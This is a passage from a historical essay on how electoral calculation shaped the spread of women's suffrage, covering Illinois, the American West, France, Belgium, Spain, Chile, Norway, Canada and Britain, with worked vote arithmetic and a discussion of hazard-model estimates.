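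The Progressives broke away from the Republicans in 1912, when former president Theodore Roosevelt ran against his own party's candidate. The split helped the Democrat Woodrow Wilson win. Catt and Shuler write in their chapter on Illinois that suffrage "prospered with the fortunes of the Progressive party" after that election. Seven states scheduled referendums on women's suffrage for November 1914.

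The 1913 Illinois House had 25 Progressives and three Socialists, according to Raupp Museum's *Illinois Women Get the Right to Vote!*. The Progressives held the balance of power, and Suffrage 2020 Illinois' *Illinois Women Gain the Vote in 1913* (2019) explains that suffragists needed only a handful of their opponents to help advance the bill.

A small party's own votes can decide the outcome in such a chamber. Suppose 45 of 100 members belong to one major party, 41 to the other and 14 to a third party that supports suffrage. If 38 of the 86 major-party members also support it, a suffrage bill passes with 52 votes. If the major parties had won the other 14 seats too, and those members had divided in the same proportion, only about six of them would have voted for the bill and it would have failed with 44. McConnaughy also uses Illinois as an example of how a few third-party members can win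 concessions by threatening to hold up a chamber's business.

The suffragists still had to organise. Grace Wilbur Trout, who led the Illinois Equal Suffrage Association, had a club formed in every state senate district and arranged events to show legislators that suffrage had local support. She kept the lobbying in the capital quiet to avoid alerting the liquor industry, which feared that women would vote for prohibition. The bill passed the Senate with 29 votes in favour. The Raupp Museum counts 15 against, while the League of Women Voters of Illinois counts 23.

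In the House, men from around the state pressed the new speaker, William McKinley, to keep the bill from a vote. McKinley asked Trout to prove that equal suffrage had support, and current opinion is the information that matters most in McConnaughy's account. A party manager looking for new voters would instead have wanted to know which party women preferred.

The bill also limited the risk to the legislators who passed it. According to the University of Illinois' *Votes for Women*, the state constitution still prevented women from voting for governor, Congress or the state House. But the US Constitution lets each state legislature decide how to choose presidential electors, so Illinois could let women vote for president by ordinary law, without a referendum. The same law let them vote in municipal elections. Members of the Illinois House could therefore satisfy supporters of suffrage without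 facing women voters at their own next election, though their parties would face them in other elections.

Teele suggests that politicians sometimes used such limited voting rights to delay wider demands or to learn how women voted. Either motive would fit Illinois. Trout's district clubs also gave politicians the kind of local organisation that Teele thinks mattered. The Progressives' seats and the speaker's question are stronger evidence for McConnaughy's account, but they don't rule out that politicians wanted women's votes.

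### Wyoming and Utah

Neither theory does much to explain why Wyoming's territorial legislature enfranchised women in 1869. Helton notes in *Woman Suffrage in the West* that William Bright proposed the bill, and Braun and Kvasnicka describe local suffrage activity as minor at best. No third party had pushed the legislature, and the territory lacked a large movement that could offer to bring women to the polls.

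Historians have suggested that Wyoming gave women the vote to gain publicity, settlers and support for statehood. The historian Alan Grimes, whom Braun and Kvasnicka quote, wrote that some western legislators saw suffrage as "a kind of political bait to lure women from the East." Some members of Congress also hoped suffrage would draw women from states with too many of them to territories with too few.

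A legislator of any party could want these advantages for a territory. Braun and Kvasnicka cite no forecast for Wyoming of which party women would support. Winning women's votes would also have gained a party little, because residents of a territory could not vote for president or governor. Women's suffrage was easier to approve as an experiment in a territory than in a state because it needed only the legislature and the governor, and Congress could cancel it if it went badly.

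Utah followed in 1870, under the control of Mormons, members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Congress was threatening to suppress polygamy, which the church practised. Grimes thought church leaders gave women the vote to show the country that polygamy did not degrade them. According to other accounts, women's votes would also protect Mormon control against newcomers, most of whom were unmarried men.

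This second motive is also an electoral calculation, but on behalf of a church rather than a party. Suppose a district has 1,000 Mormon men and 1,000 Mormon women, and 1,100 other men and 200 other women move in. The newcomers win by 1,100 to 1,000 if only men can vote, but the Mormons win by 2,000 to 1,300 if women can vote too. The usual assumption that wives would merely double their husbands' votes made suffrage attractive in Utah, because there were many wives among the Mormons and few among the newcomers.

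It is hard to show that electoral calculation led Utah Territory to give women the vote in 1870. Mormons already dominated the territory, so they didn't need women's votes to win the next election, though they could have been preparing for later ones. Impressing Congress would have been a more urgent reason. If that was the aim, it failed, because Congress took the vote away from Utah's women in 1887 as part of its campaign against polygamy. They regained it when Utah became a state in 1896.

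### The scarcity of women

Braun and Kvasnicka attribute women's suffrage in the western states to a shortage of women, which these states had in common. The table gives Braun and Kvasnicka's regional averages for men per 100 women aged 15 to 49. The other columns, calculated from these averages, show what women's share of the electorate would have been if everyone in this age group could vote.

| Region | Men per 100 women, 1870 | Women's share | Men per 100 women, 1910 | Women's share |
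|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 330 | 23% | 150 | 40% |
| Midwest | 126 | 44% | 112 | 47% |
| Northeast | 95 | 51% | 104 | 49% |
| South | 93 | 52% | 102 | 50% |

Western men would thus have given up much less power by sharing the vote. In 1870 the magazine *The Nation* dismissed Wyoming's experiment as uninformative because the women there were "but a handful."

To test the idea, Braun and Kvasnicka use a hazard model, which estimates how likely a state is to adopt a reform in a given period if it has not already done so. Their data cover 48 states and territories over five decades, and a state drops out once it enfranchises women. This leaves 221 observations. The probability h that a state adopts suffrage in a decade is

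h = 1 − exp(−exp(α + βx + other factors))

where x is the number of men per 100 women, β is the effect of this ratio, and α changes over time to allow for national trends. Each additional man per 100 women multiplies the underlying rate of adoption by exp(β).

With only the sex ratio and the time periods in the model, β is 0.007, so each additional man per 100 women raises the rate by 0.7 percent. With controls for race, immigration, religion, urbanisation, wealth, manufacturing, women's employment, territorial status and region, β rises to 0.034, or about 3.5 percent. Ratios varied so widely that this adds up. A state one standard deviation above another had 74.3 more men per 100 women, which multiplies the rate by about 12.5. (Braun and Kvasnicka give the increase as 252.6 percent, but they left out the exponential that their model requires.)

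If a state had a 5 percent chance of adopting suffrage in a decade, the same difference would raise that chance to about 47 percent in the fullest model, but only to about 8 percent in the simpler one. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the controls, and the data contain just 29 adoptions with which to estimate all their effects. The fullest model's 95 percent confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 1.05 to well over 100, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

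Several checks support the direction of the association. It remains when the five states that acted before 1900 are left out. In the 1910s, a difference of one standard deviation, by then only 20.6 men per 100 women, still went with a fourfold rate of adoption in the simpler model. Braun and Kvasnicka also use a different model that compares each state with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences between states. In that model, ten more men per 100 women go with a rise of 2.2 percentage points in the chance of adoption per decade.

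Wealth was the strongest alternative to the sex ratio as an explanation for states' adoption of women's suffrage. With the missing exponential restored to the calculation, a one-standard-deviation increase in wealth per person multiplies the adoption rate by about ten. But the West was poor when Wyoming and Utah adopted suffrage, and the wealth effect halves if 1919 adoptions are not counted. The sex ratio may also account for part of this effect, since a population with more working men has more wealth per person.

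Braun and Kvasnicka find no support for two familiar explanations of the West's lead. Territories had a simpler procedure for adopting suffrage than states, but they did not adopt it faster once other differences were controlled for. Being in the West made no clear difference either, which counts against the idea that frontier life made men more egalitarian. Northeastern states also gave married women property rights earlier than western states did. Utah is an exception to the main finding, because it had nearly equal numbers of men and women yet was the second to adopt women's suffrage.

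### Low risk and other explanations for the same pattern

Granting suffrage where women were scarce fits electoral calculation if politicians mainly feared misjudging how women would vote, because fewer new voters meant a smaller possible loss. Suppose a district has 1,000 male voters, and women unexpectedly favour the other party by 55 percent to 45. The party that enfranchised them loses 30 votes from its margin if 300 women vote, and 100 if 1,000 do.

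But a small group also offers fewer votes to gain. If women had favoured the party by the same percentage margin, it would have gained 30 votes instead of 100. A vulnerable party looking for new supporters should often prefer a large group, so the finding fits cautious politicians better than ambitious ones. It also fits men who gave no thought to parties and simply wanted to keep most of the power.

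Scarcity could have helped women in other ways. Western politicians may have hoped to attract more women, and women may have had more influence over men who had trouble finding wives. Braun and Kvasnicka acknowledge that their statistics cannot distinguish between these mechanisms. In 2010 they thought the wish to attract women could matter only for the first reforms, because the West kept its lead for decades. In their 2011 version, they left the relative importance of this motive and low risk to later research.

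New western states also tended to have loose party systems, as Colorado did. None of Braun and Kvasnicka's controls measures party competition or the strength of third parties, so the estimated effect of the sex ratio may partly reflect these factors. In one check, they predict the sex ratio from a state's location, including its distance from New York. This removes some sources of error, but distance from New York may also predict how recently a state's parties had formed. A fuller test would put the sex ratio, party competition and third-party votes in the same model.

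### Separating Teele's explanation from McConnaughy's

Teele and McConnaughy both expect close elections to help suffrage, so a link between competition and reform cannot show which account is right. They differ on whose votes politicians were worried about. The table lists what a historian would expect to find under each account.

| Evidence | If Teele is right | If McConnaughy is right |
|---|---|---|
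| Party managers' private estimates | How women would vote | How many existing voters would defect over suffrage |
| Legislators who change sides | Members of a party that expects to win women's votes | Members of any party who depend on pro-suffrage farmers, unions or third-party voters |
| Close elections and a large women's movement, but no allies with votes | Reform is likely | Reform is unlikely |
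| Strong demand from existing voters, but little prospect of women's votes for the governing party | Reform is unlikely | Reform is likely |

The dates of reform partly support McConnaughy. Mead credits Populists with the referendums of the 1890s and describes the Progressives as allies in the early 1900s. No state enfranchised women between 1897 and 1909, after the Populists' decline and before the Progressives formed a national party. However, suffrage organisations and competition between the major parties also changed in those years, and Washington and California enfranchised women before the Progressives formed their party in 1912.

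Third parties create a further problem for statistical tests because they make politics more competitive. If a third party wins 14 of 100 seats and neither major party has a majority, the legislature will score as highly competitive on many measures. A researcher could then attribute a reform to competition for women's votes when the third party had demanded it. To avoid this, the researcher would need to compare equally competitive legislatures with and without third-party members, and to measure the women's movement separately from its alliances.

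*Votes for Women*, a survey of economic research on women's suffrage, concludes that no single theory explains the reform in the United States, so the role of partisan calculation may differ by state. In Illinois, roll calls could show whether Republicans from districts with many Progressive voters were more likely than other Republicans to support the 1913 suffrage bill. Evidence that they also expected women to vote Republican would have to come from their letters or from party estimates made before the vote.

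## Parties that resisted women's suffrage for fear of Catholic voters

American politicians had little idea which party women would favour, but many politicians in France, Belgium, Spain and Chile expected women to vote for Catholic or conservative parties. They reasoned that women were more devout than men and would vote as their priests advised. This gave anticlerical parties, which wanted to keep the Church out of schools and government, an electoral reason to oppose women's suffrage, even though their belief in equal rights seemed to require it. It also gave conservatives who thought women belonged at home a reason to support the reform.

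Fear of Catholic voters helps to explain why support for women's suffrage was not confined to the left. Teele found that when 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia gave women the vote, nearly equal numbers had leaders from the left, centre and right.

### What French Radicals feared

France's centre-left Radicals had built their politics on the struggle with the Catholic Church that led to the separation of Church and state in 1905. *Clericals, Anticlericals and the Women's Movement in France under the Third Republic* notes that anticlericals also accused the Church of oppressing women, most famously in a polemic by the historian Jules Michelet. But the belief that priests controlled women also became an argument against letting them vote. A newspaper cable from Paris in November 1913 reported that the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had rejected women's suffrage by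 311 votes to 133. Opponents had argued that the clergy's influence over women would endanger the Republic.

A Radical could lose his seat even if only a small majority of women voted as their priests wished. Suppose he wins by 5,200 votes to 4,800 when only men vote. If 11,000 women also vote and 52 percent of them choose his opponent, he loses by 40 votes. Women outnumbered men in France after the First World War, by 1.7 or 1.8 million according to Alexandre Bérard, a senator who led the opposition to women's suffrage.

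Parties had little evidence for their forecast of how women would vote. In *Entre principes et pragmatisme*, a study of the French debates, Verjus (2000) finds that politicians relied on a long literary tradition and their own experiences. Jean Philip, a Radical who lost an election near Toulouse in November 1919, blamed the women who had glared at him at his meetings, although none of them could vote. His defeat had other possible explanations, since voters blamed his party for failing to foresee or shorten the war, and many of the conservative candidates were wounded veterans.

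Jules Jeanneney presided over the French Senate from 1932 until the Second World War and kept women's suffrage off its agenda. He told the suffragist Louise Weiss that he opposed her cause because of a vote in the small commune in eastern France where he was mayor. He had let women take part in a local poll on moving the feast of Saint Christopher, which clashed with the harvest. The move seemed likely to pass until the priest announced from the pulpit that it would offend the saint, and the women voted against it as a bloc. The story is poor evidence about national elections, because a priest would have more influence over the date of a saint's day than over almost any other question.

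French senators did not share the common American assumption that wives would vote as their husbands did. In 1922, when a speaker mentioned husbands' influence, a colleague jeered, "Count on that!"

### The Chamber's vote of 1919

In May 1919 the Chamber debated a bill that would have let women aged 30 and over vote in local elections. Louis Andrieux and Jean Bon proposed giving all women the same political rights as men instead. Andrieux argued that in a democracy, people who do not vote do not count. René Viviani, a former prime minister, said men had little reason to be proud of their record of governing alone. On 20 May the Chamber adopted the wider proposal by 344 votes to 97, or 329 to 95 according to the Assemblée nationale's own chronology.

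Teele's chapter on France, *The “Clerical Peril” and Radical Opposition to Female Voters in France*, describes the majority for women's suffrage as a mixture of Socialists, conservative republicans, the right and some Radicals. Many other Radicals voted against, as did nearly every member of Georges Clemenceau's cabinet. Because conservatives often supported the measure and self-described reformers opposed it, Teele (2016) concludes in *Political Cleavages and Opposition to Female Voters in France, 1918-1944* that strategic considerations were important.

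Some Radicals had nevertheless voted for a reform that their party expected to hurt it. Opponents in the Senate had an explanation, which was that the deputies had voted for show and relied on the Senate to kill the bill. The historians Steven Hause and Anne Kenney later supported this view. They counted twelve senators who had voted for suffrage as deputies in 1919, and found that only five did so again in 1922. Verjus went back to the lists and found 58 senators who had been deputies in 1919:

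| Position as a deputy, 1919 | Vote as a senator, 1922 | Senators |
|---|---|---|
| For | For | 20 |
| Against | Against | 23 |
| Against | For | 8 |
| For | Against | 7 |

About seven in ten of the earlier supporters voted for suffrage again (Verjus's article gives both 20 of 27 and 18 of 26). This makes an organised bluff unlikely, though 27 men are a small and perhaps untypical sample of the 344 who voted yes. Even without such a plot, a deputy could support the bill more easily because the Senate might stop it, as referendums had often stopped similar bills in American states.

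### The Senate's refusals

The day after the Chamber voted, Émile Combes told the Democratic Left, the mostly Radical group he led in the Senate, to reject the bill. Combes had been prime minister during the fight over separating Church and state. The Senate set up a committee made up mostly of opponents, and it rarely met. Bérard wrote the committee's report in 1919, but the Senate did not discuss it until November 1922. *René Héry, portrait d'un antisuffragiste* (2022) presents this delay as the Senate's chief strategy. Bérard declared in the report that women's hands were made for kissing, according to a 2015 French Senate colloquium.

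On 21 November 1922 the senators refused, by 156 votes to 134, even to discuss the bill's articles. Twelve senators could have reversed the result by changing sides. (The colloquium gives the vote as 150 to 136.) Verjus reports that over 60 percent of the left voted against the bill and 70 percent of conservatives voted for it, although senators in the same group often voted differently.

Opponents said women were too inexperienced to vote and had not asked to, although suffragists had collected 505,972 votes in favour in an unofficial poll of women in 1914, according to the Archives du Var's *Chronologie droit de vote des femmes en France*. Verjus thinks such arguments, and the many jokes about women, hid an electoral motive. She notes that senators laughed at the jokes but became serious when they discussed how women would vote. The tone of a debate is weak evidence, since people can joke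 about views they sincerely hold. But the deputies of 1919 had also thought of women as a group with its own political character, and had used this as an argument for giving them the vote. This kind of prejudice therefore cannot by itself explain why the Senate refused.

Senators also had their own seats to consider, because local councils supplied most of the electors who chose them. If women voted in municipal elections, they could eventually change who sat in the Senate. Philip, by then a senator, suggested letting women vote only for the national legislature. The deputies could then test the reform on themselves, he said, like doctors injecting themselves with a new serum. Another senator, Isidore Cuminal, warned a Radical congress in 1927 that even a municipal vote for women would end republican majorities in most of France.

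These men saw protecting their party as nearly the same as protecting the Republic. Philip compared the Republic to a boat that women might capsize while learning to swim. A Radical could therefore sincerely believe he was defending democracy while keeping half the adult population from voting.

Teele argues that women with the education and money to lead a suffrage campaign sometimes cared more about preserving their preferred form of government than about voting. In France, some republican feminists put protecting the Republic before winning the vote. Their hesitation kept the movement smaller, which made it easier for senators to claim that women did not want the reform.

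The deputies kept returning to the subject:

| Date | What the Chamber approved | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 1925 | Votes for women in local elections | 389 | 140 |
| 12 July 1927 | A request that the government hurry the Senate | 396 | 94 |
| 12 February 1932 | An electoral bill that included women's suffrage | 319 | 1 |
| 31 March 1932 | Another request for pressure on the Senate | 446 | 60 |
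| 30 July 1936 | Women's suffrage | 495 | 0 |

Support was weaker than these majorities suggest. The Otago Daily Times' *French Politics* (1932) reported that the whole left except the Communists had walked out before the February 1932 vote. In 1936 the government abstained. The Senate rejected women's suffrage again in 1932 and never scheduled the 1936 bill, so the deputies risked very little in the later votes.

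The French Senate's veto of women's suffrage ended when the Senate stopped sitting. During the German occupation, a provisional assembly in Algiers planned how to govern France after its liberation. On 24 March 1944 it voted 51 to 16 for a proposal by Fernand Grenier, a Communist, to give women the vote. Charles de Gaulle's ordinance of 21 April put the decision into law, and women first voted in the municipal elections of April 1945. According to INA's *Le vote des femmes (1944)* (2021), the majority wanted to use the Senate's temporary absence to catch up with other democracies.

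Politicians still expected women to be conservative, but parties of the right now saw them as a defence against the Communists, the political scientist Mariette Sineau told the Senate colloquium. Georges Bidault, a Christian Democratic leader, reportedly predicted that women, the bishops and the Holy Spirit would give his party a hundred deputies. The Communists had therefore proposed a reform that many people expected to help their opponents, which makes it the clearest French case of a party acting against the usual electoral calculation. They may, however, have hoped to prove the forecast wrong, because they had been putting women on their municipal lists since 1925.

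### Belgium's bargain

In Belgium, the party that expected to gain from women's votes was in government. The Catholic party had ruled alone from 1884 until the First World War, in later years under a system that gave some men two or three votes. After the war it could no longer defend this system. The Belgian Senate's *Suffrage universel pur et simple* quotes the Socialist leader Emile Vandervelde as saying that soldiers had won the right to vote at 21. If the Catholics had to give up the extra votes, they could hope that women's votes would make up the loss.

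Liberals and Socialists resisted women's suffrage because they too expected the clergy to influence women, according to the Belgian Senate's *Le droit de vote pour les femmes*. The Socialists' resistance conflicted with their 1894 programme, which called for equal rights. They had already set that demand aside in 1902 to keep Liberal support for manhood suffrage.

The parties compromised. In 1919 all men aged 21 and over gained an equal vote, but the only women who could vote in national elections were certain widows and widowed mothers of men killed in the war, and women whom the Germans had imprisoned for patriotic acts. Parliament gave women the municipal vote in 1920. The constitutional revision of 1921 allowed Parliament to give women the national vote by an ordinary law, but only with a two-thirds majority.

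That threshold let the Socialists block the reform without the Liberals. They won 70 of the 186 seats in the lower house in 1919, and 63 opponents were enough to block it if every member voted. Catholic deputies also tried to pass a bill giving women the vote in provincial elections, and their colleague Heyman wrote the committee's report on it.

In 1947 the Belgian Socialists formed a coalition with the Catholic party's successor, and in March 1948 Parliament gave women the national vote. French and Italian women were voting by then, which made a refusal harder to defend. The electorate rose from 28 to 58 percent of the population at the 1949 election, the first under the new law.

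### Campoamor and Kent

Spain became a republic in April 1931. Its provisional government let women stand for parliament but not vote, so male voters elected Clara Campoamor and Victoria Kent to help write the constitution. Both were republican lawyers, Campoamor from the Radical Party and Kent from the Radical Socialists, who were further to the left.

On 1 October Kent asked parliament to postpone women's suffrage. She thought most women did not yet support the Republic and needed a few years to see what it would do for them and their children, though she did not doubt that they were capable of voting. She said she would have asked for women's suffrage at once if most Spanish women had been workers or university students.

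Campoamor replied that the Republic could not make women earn a right that it gave men automatically. She also disputed the electoral calculation, warning that if the Republic rejected women, conservative women would look to a dictatorship and progressive women to communism. Kent thought parliament had to wait for time to change women's loyalties, but Campoamor believed those loyalties would depend partly on what parliament did that day.

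Parliament approved women's suffrage by 161 votes to 121, with many deputies absent or abstaining. Most Socialists voted in favour, along with the right and several small republican and regional groups. The Radical Socialists and Manuel Azaña's Republican Action voted against, as did the Radicals, except Campoamor and a few colleagues. The Radicals had earlier tried to leave the details to ordinary law, which would have let a later parliament take the vote back if women supported the right. In December a second attempt to postpone women's suffrage failed by 131 votes to 127.

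The right was expected to gain from women's suffrage and voted for it. Most Socialists also voted for it, in line with their party's programme, although they were expected to lose by it. Indalecio Prieto, one of the Socialist leaders, called the result a stab in the back for the Republic. Some Socialists may have hoped to win over working women in time, but they could see the immediate risk, and the reform would have failed if the party had sided with Kent.

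Women first voted in a Spanish general election in November 1933, and the right won. Many republicans blamed women, but much else had changed since 1931. Republicans and Socialists, who had mostly run together in 1931, now mostly ran separately against an alliance of the right. This lost them many seats because the electoral law gave most of a district's seats to the leading list.

Suppose a district has ten seats, eight for the leading list and two for the runner-up. A left-wing alliance beats the right by 55 percent to 45 and takes eight seats. If the alliance then splits into lists with 30 and 25 percent, the right takes eight seats with the same 45 percent, without any voter changing sides or any woman voting.

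Anarchists also urged their supporters to abstain in 1933, and many workers and peasants were disappointed with the government's record. Officials did not count men's and women's ballots separately, so the totals cannot show how women voted. Women voted again in February 1936 and may have leaned right in both elections, but the left, reunited as the Popular Front, won. Campoamor and Kent had both lost their seats in 1933. In 1936 Campoamor published a defence of her position and blamed the left's 1933 defeat on its divisions.

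### Chile's feminine reserve

In 1875 women in several Chilean towns tried to register to vote, because the constitution did not expressly exclude them. Lawmakers expressly excluded them in 1884. The Conservatives, the party closest to the Church, introduced the first suffrage bill in Congress in 1917. Many Chileans believed that the Church had what Teele calls a "feminine reserve", a large body of Catholic women who would vote conservative once enfranchised.

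Some feminists also worried that women would vote for clerical parties. Amanda Labarca, a leading Chilean suffragist, wrote to the Uruguayan feminist Paulina Luisi in 1922 that women's votes might strengthen the "clerical-conservative party" and delay liberal progress. The historian Corinne Pernet, whom Teele cites, attributes the slow pace of the Chilean campaign to Labarca's concerns.

Castillo (2019), in *Explaining Female Suffrage Reform in Latin America*, argues that politicians had to think the reform both right and useful before they would pass it. Before the Second World War, these motives usually conflicted. A party that believed in equality might expect to lose women's votes, while one that hoped to win them might dislike the idea of women in politics. Where the two sides were about equally strong, the reform did not pass.

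Castillo describes early Chile as having both strong parties and a strong women's movement. Under Teele's general argument, this combination should have led to reform. Castillo also finds that electoral competition and the strength of the movement do not explain the timing of reform across Latin America. Teele could answer that a strong movement does not help if it confirms a governing party's fears.

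In 1934 Chile let women vote in municipal elections, and Castillo finds that the two motives did coincide in this decision. It risked much less than letting women vote in national elections. Women voted at separate polling stations, so parties could compare their votes with men's at every municipal election from 1935, using figures that French and Spanish politicians lacked. Women favoured the Conservatives more than men did, which gave anticlerical parties a better reason to delay letting women vote nationally.

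The Cold War changed the Radicals' calculation. President Gabriel González Videla, a Radical who had come to office with Communist support, turned against the Communists, and his government banned their party in 1948. The Radicals now saw Catholic women less as a danger and more as possible allies against communism. After the Second World War it was also harder to call a country democratic if its women could not vote. Chile gave women the national vote in January 1949.

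### Reform without a reliable forecast

Ecuador enfranchised women in 1929 and Uruguay in 1932, well before Chile. Castillo attributes both reforms mainly to politicians' beliefs about what was right. In Uruguay, divisions over class and religion were weak, and the parties largely agreed on the principle. In Ecuador, there was no mass suffrage movement, and the question had not become a major partisan fight. Belief in equality had more influence when politicians could not easily tell who would benefit, or did not think it mattered much.

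New Zealand's politicians also had no earlier women's votes to consult. The political scientist Mariel Barnes argues that they inferred women's party loyalties from ideas about female character rather than from what the suffrage movement told them. French politicians similarly inferred women's loyalties from their piety. Their guess that women would lean towards the Church was plausible, but they could not say by how much, and they resisted the local voting that would have let them find out.

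## Admitting only some women: Norway, Canada and Britain

A party that expects women's votes to hurt it can write a law that gives the vote only to the women most likely to support the party. A limited franchise suits a party that can no longer stop a reform, or one that wants the votes of only part of a group.

Suppose a conservative party wins a seat by 5,100 votes to 4,900 when only men vote. Of the 10,000 women there, 3,000 would meet a property test, and they favour the party by 60 percent to 40. The other 7,000 favour its rival by 56 percent to 44. The party wins by 800 votes if only the women with property vote, but loses by 40 if all the women do.

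Teele argues that electoral competition explains why many countries first gave women the vote on narrower terms than men. When conservative parties had to accept a reform, she writes, they often demanded that it cover only their potential supporters. To write such a law, a party needs a test that separates its likely supporters from other women, such as income, age or a family tie. Norway, Canada and Britain all first limited which women could vote, and all removed the limits within about ten years. The evidence that a party wrote the limits for its own advantage is much stronger for Canada than for Norway.

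### Norway's income test

In 1898 the Storting, Norway's parliament, gave the vote to all men over 25 and to no women. According to the Storting's *Enfranchised are the Norwegian Citizens* (2013), the debate showed that many members would have supported a limited vote for women had anyone proposed it. The country's main suffrage association then stopped demanding the vote "on the same conditions as for men". In 1901 women above a certain income gained the vote in local elections, the kind of trial that French senators later refused to hold. For the next few years the Storting rejected anything wider, saying it should first learn from this change.

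Norwegian women also showed that they could organise. In 1905 the Storting refused to let them vote in the referendum on leaving the union with Sweden, in which 368,208 men voted to leave. Nearly 300,000 women instead signed petitions in support of leaving.

On 14 June 1907 the Storting rejected votes for all women by about three to two, as OUPblog's *Norway gives women partial suffrage* reports, and adopted an income test by 96 votes to 25. The thresholds were 400 kroner a year in towns and 300 in the countryside, according to UiT, and a woman could also qualify through her husband's income. The members who had supported votes for all women, about two fifths of the total, could have supplied only about half of the 96 votes for the income test. The rest came from men who wanted some women to vote but not all.

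An income test would have appealed to a conservative party, because poor men could already vote and the new women voters would be better off on average than the men. But the totals don't show which parties insisted on the test, and the Storting's *Anna Rogstad* reports that a suffrage association had proposed the restricted version as an alternative. Some suffragists probably thought it was the most they could get. Kjønnsforskning.no's *Wealthy women voted first* describes strong class distinctions within the campaign, so others may not have minded leaving poorer women out.

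The limit lasted six years. All women gained the local vote in 1910, a proposal to extend the national vote failed in 1911, and the next election removed the remaining opposition. By 1913 every party had promised equal suffrage, and the Storting approved it unanimously.

### Canada's soldiers' relatives

In 1917 Canada's Conservative prime minister, Robert Borden, introduced conscription and faced an election over it. Five provinces had enfranchised women by that spring. In much of the country, federal law gave the federal vote to "persons" who could vote in their province, and many women therefore expected to vote in the election. The justice minister announced that women were not "persons" under that law.

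In September Parliament passed the Wartime Elections Act, which gave the federal vote to the wives, widows, mothers, sisters and daughters of men who were serving overseas or had died there. Most other women in the five provinces still could not vote in the federal election. Campbell (2019) argues in *The War-Time Elections Act and Women Voters in 1917* that the main goal was to neutralise Liberal support in the West, where Liberal governments had enfranchised women and might expect their gratitude.

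Arthur Meighen, the minister who introduced the Act, said that these women would speak for soldiers who could not vote. They were also likely to want reinforcements for their relatives. The test also helped the government by admitting a much larger share of women in Alberta than in Quebec, which strongly opposed conscription. An MP told the House that Alberta had sent 55 percent of its military-age men born in Canada or Britain, while Quebec had sent 13 percent.

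The same Act took the vote from most citizens who had been born in enemy territory and naturalised after March 1902. It also disfranchised conscientious objectors and two pacifist religious communities, the Mennonites and the Doukhobors. Immigrants could keep the vote if a close relative was serving. The rules were so complicated that the *Edmonton Bulletin* ran a regular column called "Have I a Vote?"

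Removing an opposing voter raises a party's margin as much as adding a supporter. Suppose the Liberals lead a western seat by 2,600 votes to 2,400. The Act disfranchises 400 immigrants, 300 of them Liberals, and enfranchises 600 soldiers' relatives, 450 of whom support the government. The government now wins by 2,750 to 2,450. If it had instead disfranchised no one and admitted all 4,000 women in the seat, and 55 percent of them had voted Liberal, it would have lost by 600.

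A companion law, the Military Voters Act, extended the vote to British subjects in the Canadian forces who had never lived in Canada. Campbell notes that officials could encourage soldiers to have their votes counted in constituencies where those votes would be most useful. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *War-time Elections Act (1917)* concludes that the two laws were meant to rig the franchise and ensure a victory for conscription.

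Borden's Unionist coalition won the December election, in which about 500,000 women voted. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Wartime Elections Act*, the Act increased his support but wasn't a major factor in the result. Campbell gives more weight to the Liberals who had joined the coalition. Coalition and opposition Liberals together outnumbered Conservatives in the new parliament, so Borden could not have won with his own party alone. To credit the Act with the victory, a historian would have to show that the votes it added and removed exceeded the Unionist majority in enough seats to change the result.

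The evidence of partisan intent is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the Act decided the election. The Act also cost the Conservatives support in Quebec and among immigrant groups for decades. In 1918 Parliament gave most women the federal vote. Teele thinks Canada's Conservatives knew wider reform was coming and wanted to shape it themselves.

### The Conciliation Bills

British parties disagreed about which women should vote long before they agreed to give the vote to any. Most men qualified to vote by occupying a home. If women had qualified the same way, most of the new voters would have been widows and single women, because the law usually treated the husband as the occupier of a married couple's home. Many Liberals expected these women to be well off and vote Conservative. Many Conservatives accepted votes for women with property but feared universal suffrage. Labour wanted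 votes for all adults.

In 1910 a cross-party group of MPs, the Conciliation Committee, looked for a bill that suffragists in every party could support. Its first bill would have given the vote to about a million women occupiers. The Cabinet let it pass its second reading, the vote on the principle of a bill, and then sent it to a committee of the whole House, which effectively killed it (Holton, *Feminism and Democracy*, 1980). A second bill removed a £10 property qualification that might have let rich men create votes by dividing their property among female relatives. It passed its second reading in 1911 by a majority of 167, and the Liberal prime minister, H. H. Asquith, promised time for such a bill the following year.

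David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, supported women's suffrage but wanted to stop this version of it. In September 1911 he warned the Liberal chief whip that it would "on balance add hundreds of thousands of votes throughout the country" to the Conservatives. He wanted the Liberals to enfranchise working men's wives as well or leave women out altogether. At least 60 percent of a million new voters would have had to back the Conservatives to increase their margin by even 200,000.

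The Liberals also asked their local agents, and in November the head of the party's registration department reported that almost all of them thought a reform like the Conciliation Bill would hurt the party. The letter and the agents' report are direct evidence of electoral calculation, and both date from before any woman could vote for Parliament.

The Liberals, who feared the bill would give votes to rich women, may have miscalculated. Kathleen Courtney, a leader of the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, argued that most women occupiers had small incomes or worked for a living. Her organisation studied the local registers in four towns to prove it. But the National Union wanted the bill to pass, so it had its own reason to find working women on the registers.

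That November Asquith announced a government bill to give the vote to nearly all men, which MPs could amend to include women. Lloyd George planned an amendment to admit wives, and boasted that the new bill had "torpedoed" the Conciliation Bill. But a wider measure would lose the Conservatives who had supported the narrower Conciliation Bill. Most MPs supported women's suffrage in principle, but any particular set of terms might divide them.

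The third Conciliation Bill failed by 14 votes in March 1912. The table gives the votes of the two groups whose support fell most.

| | For, 1911 | Against, 1911 | For, 1912 | Against, 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 145 | 36 | 117 | 73 |
| Irish Nationalists | 31 | 9 | 3 | 35 |

The bill would have passed if either group had voted as it did the year before. The Irish Nationalists changed their votes because they needed Asquith's government to deliver self-government for Ireland and did not want to embarrass him by passing a reform he opposed. How women would vote had little to do with it. Some Liberals also wanted to avoid embarrassing Asquith. The militant suffragettes of the Women's Social and Political Union had angered MPs by smashing windows, and strikes kept several of the bill's Labour supporters away. Fear that the women it admitted would vote Conservative had weakened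 the bill well before the vote, but this was only one cause of the defeat.

### The suffragists' agreement with Labour

The National Union, which kept to lawful methods, was non-partisan, but many of its leaders were Liberals. After the defeat it decided it could no longer rely on the promises of individual MPs, and looked for a party that would commit to women's suffrage. Labour's conference had declared in January 1912 that any franchise reform that excluded women would be unacceptable. In May the National Union set up the Election Fighting Fund to support Labour candidates against Liberals who opposed women's suffrage.

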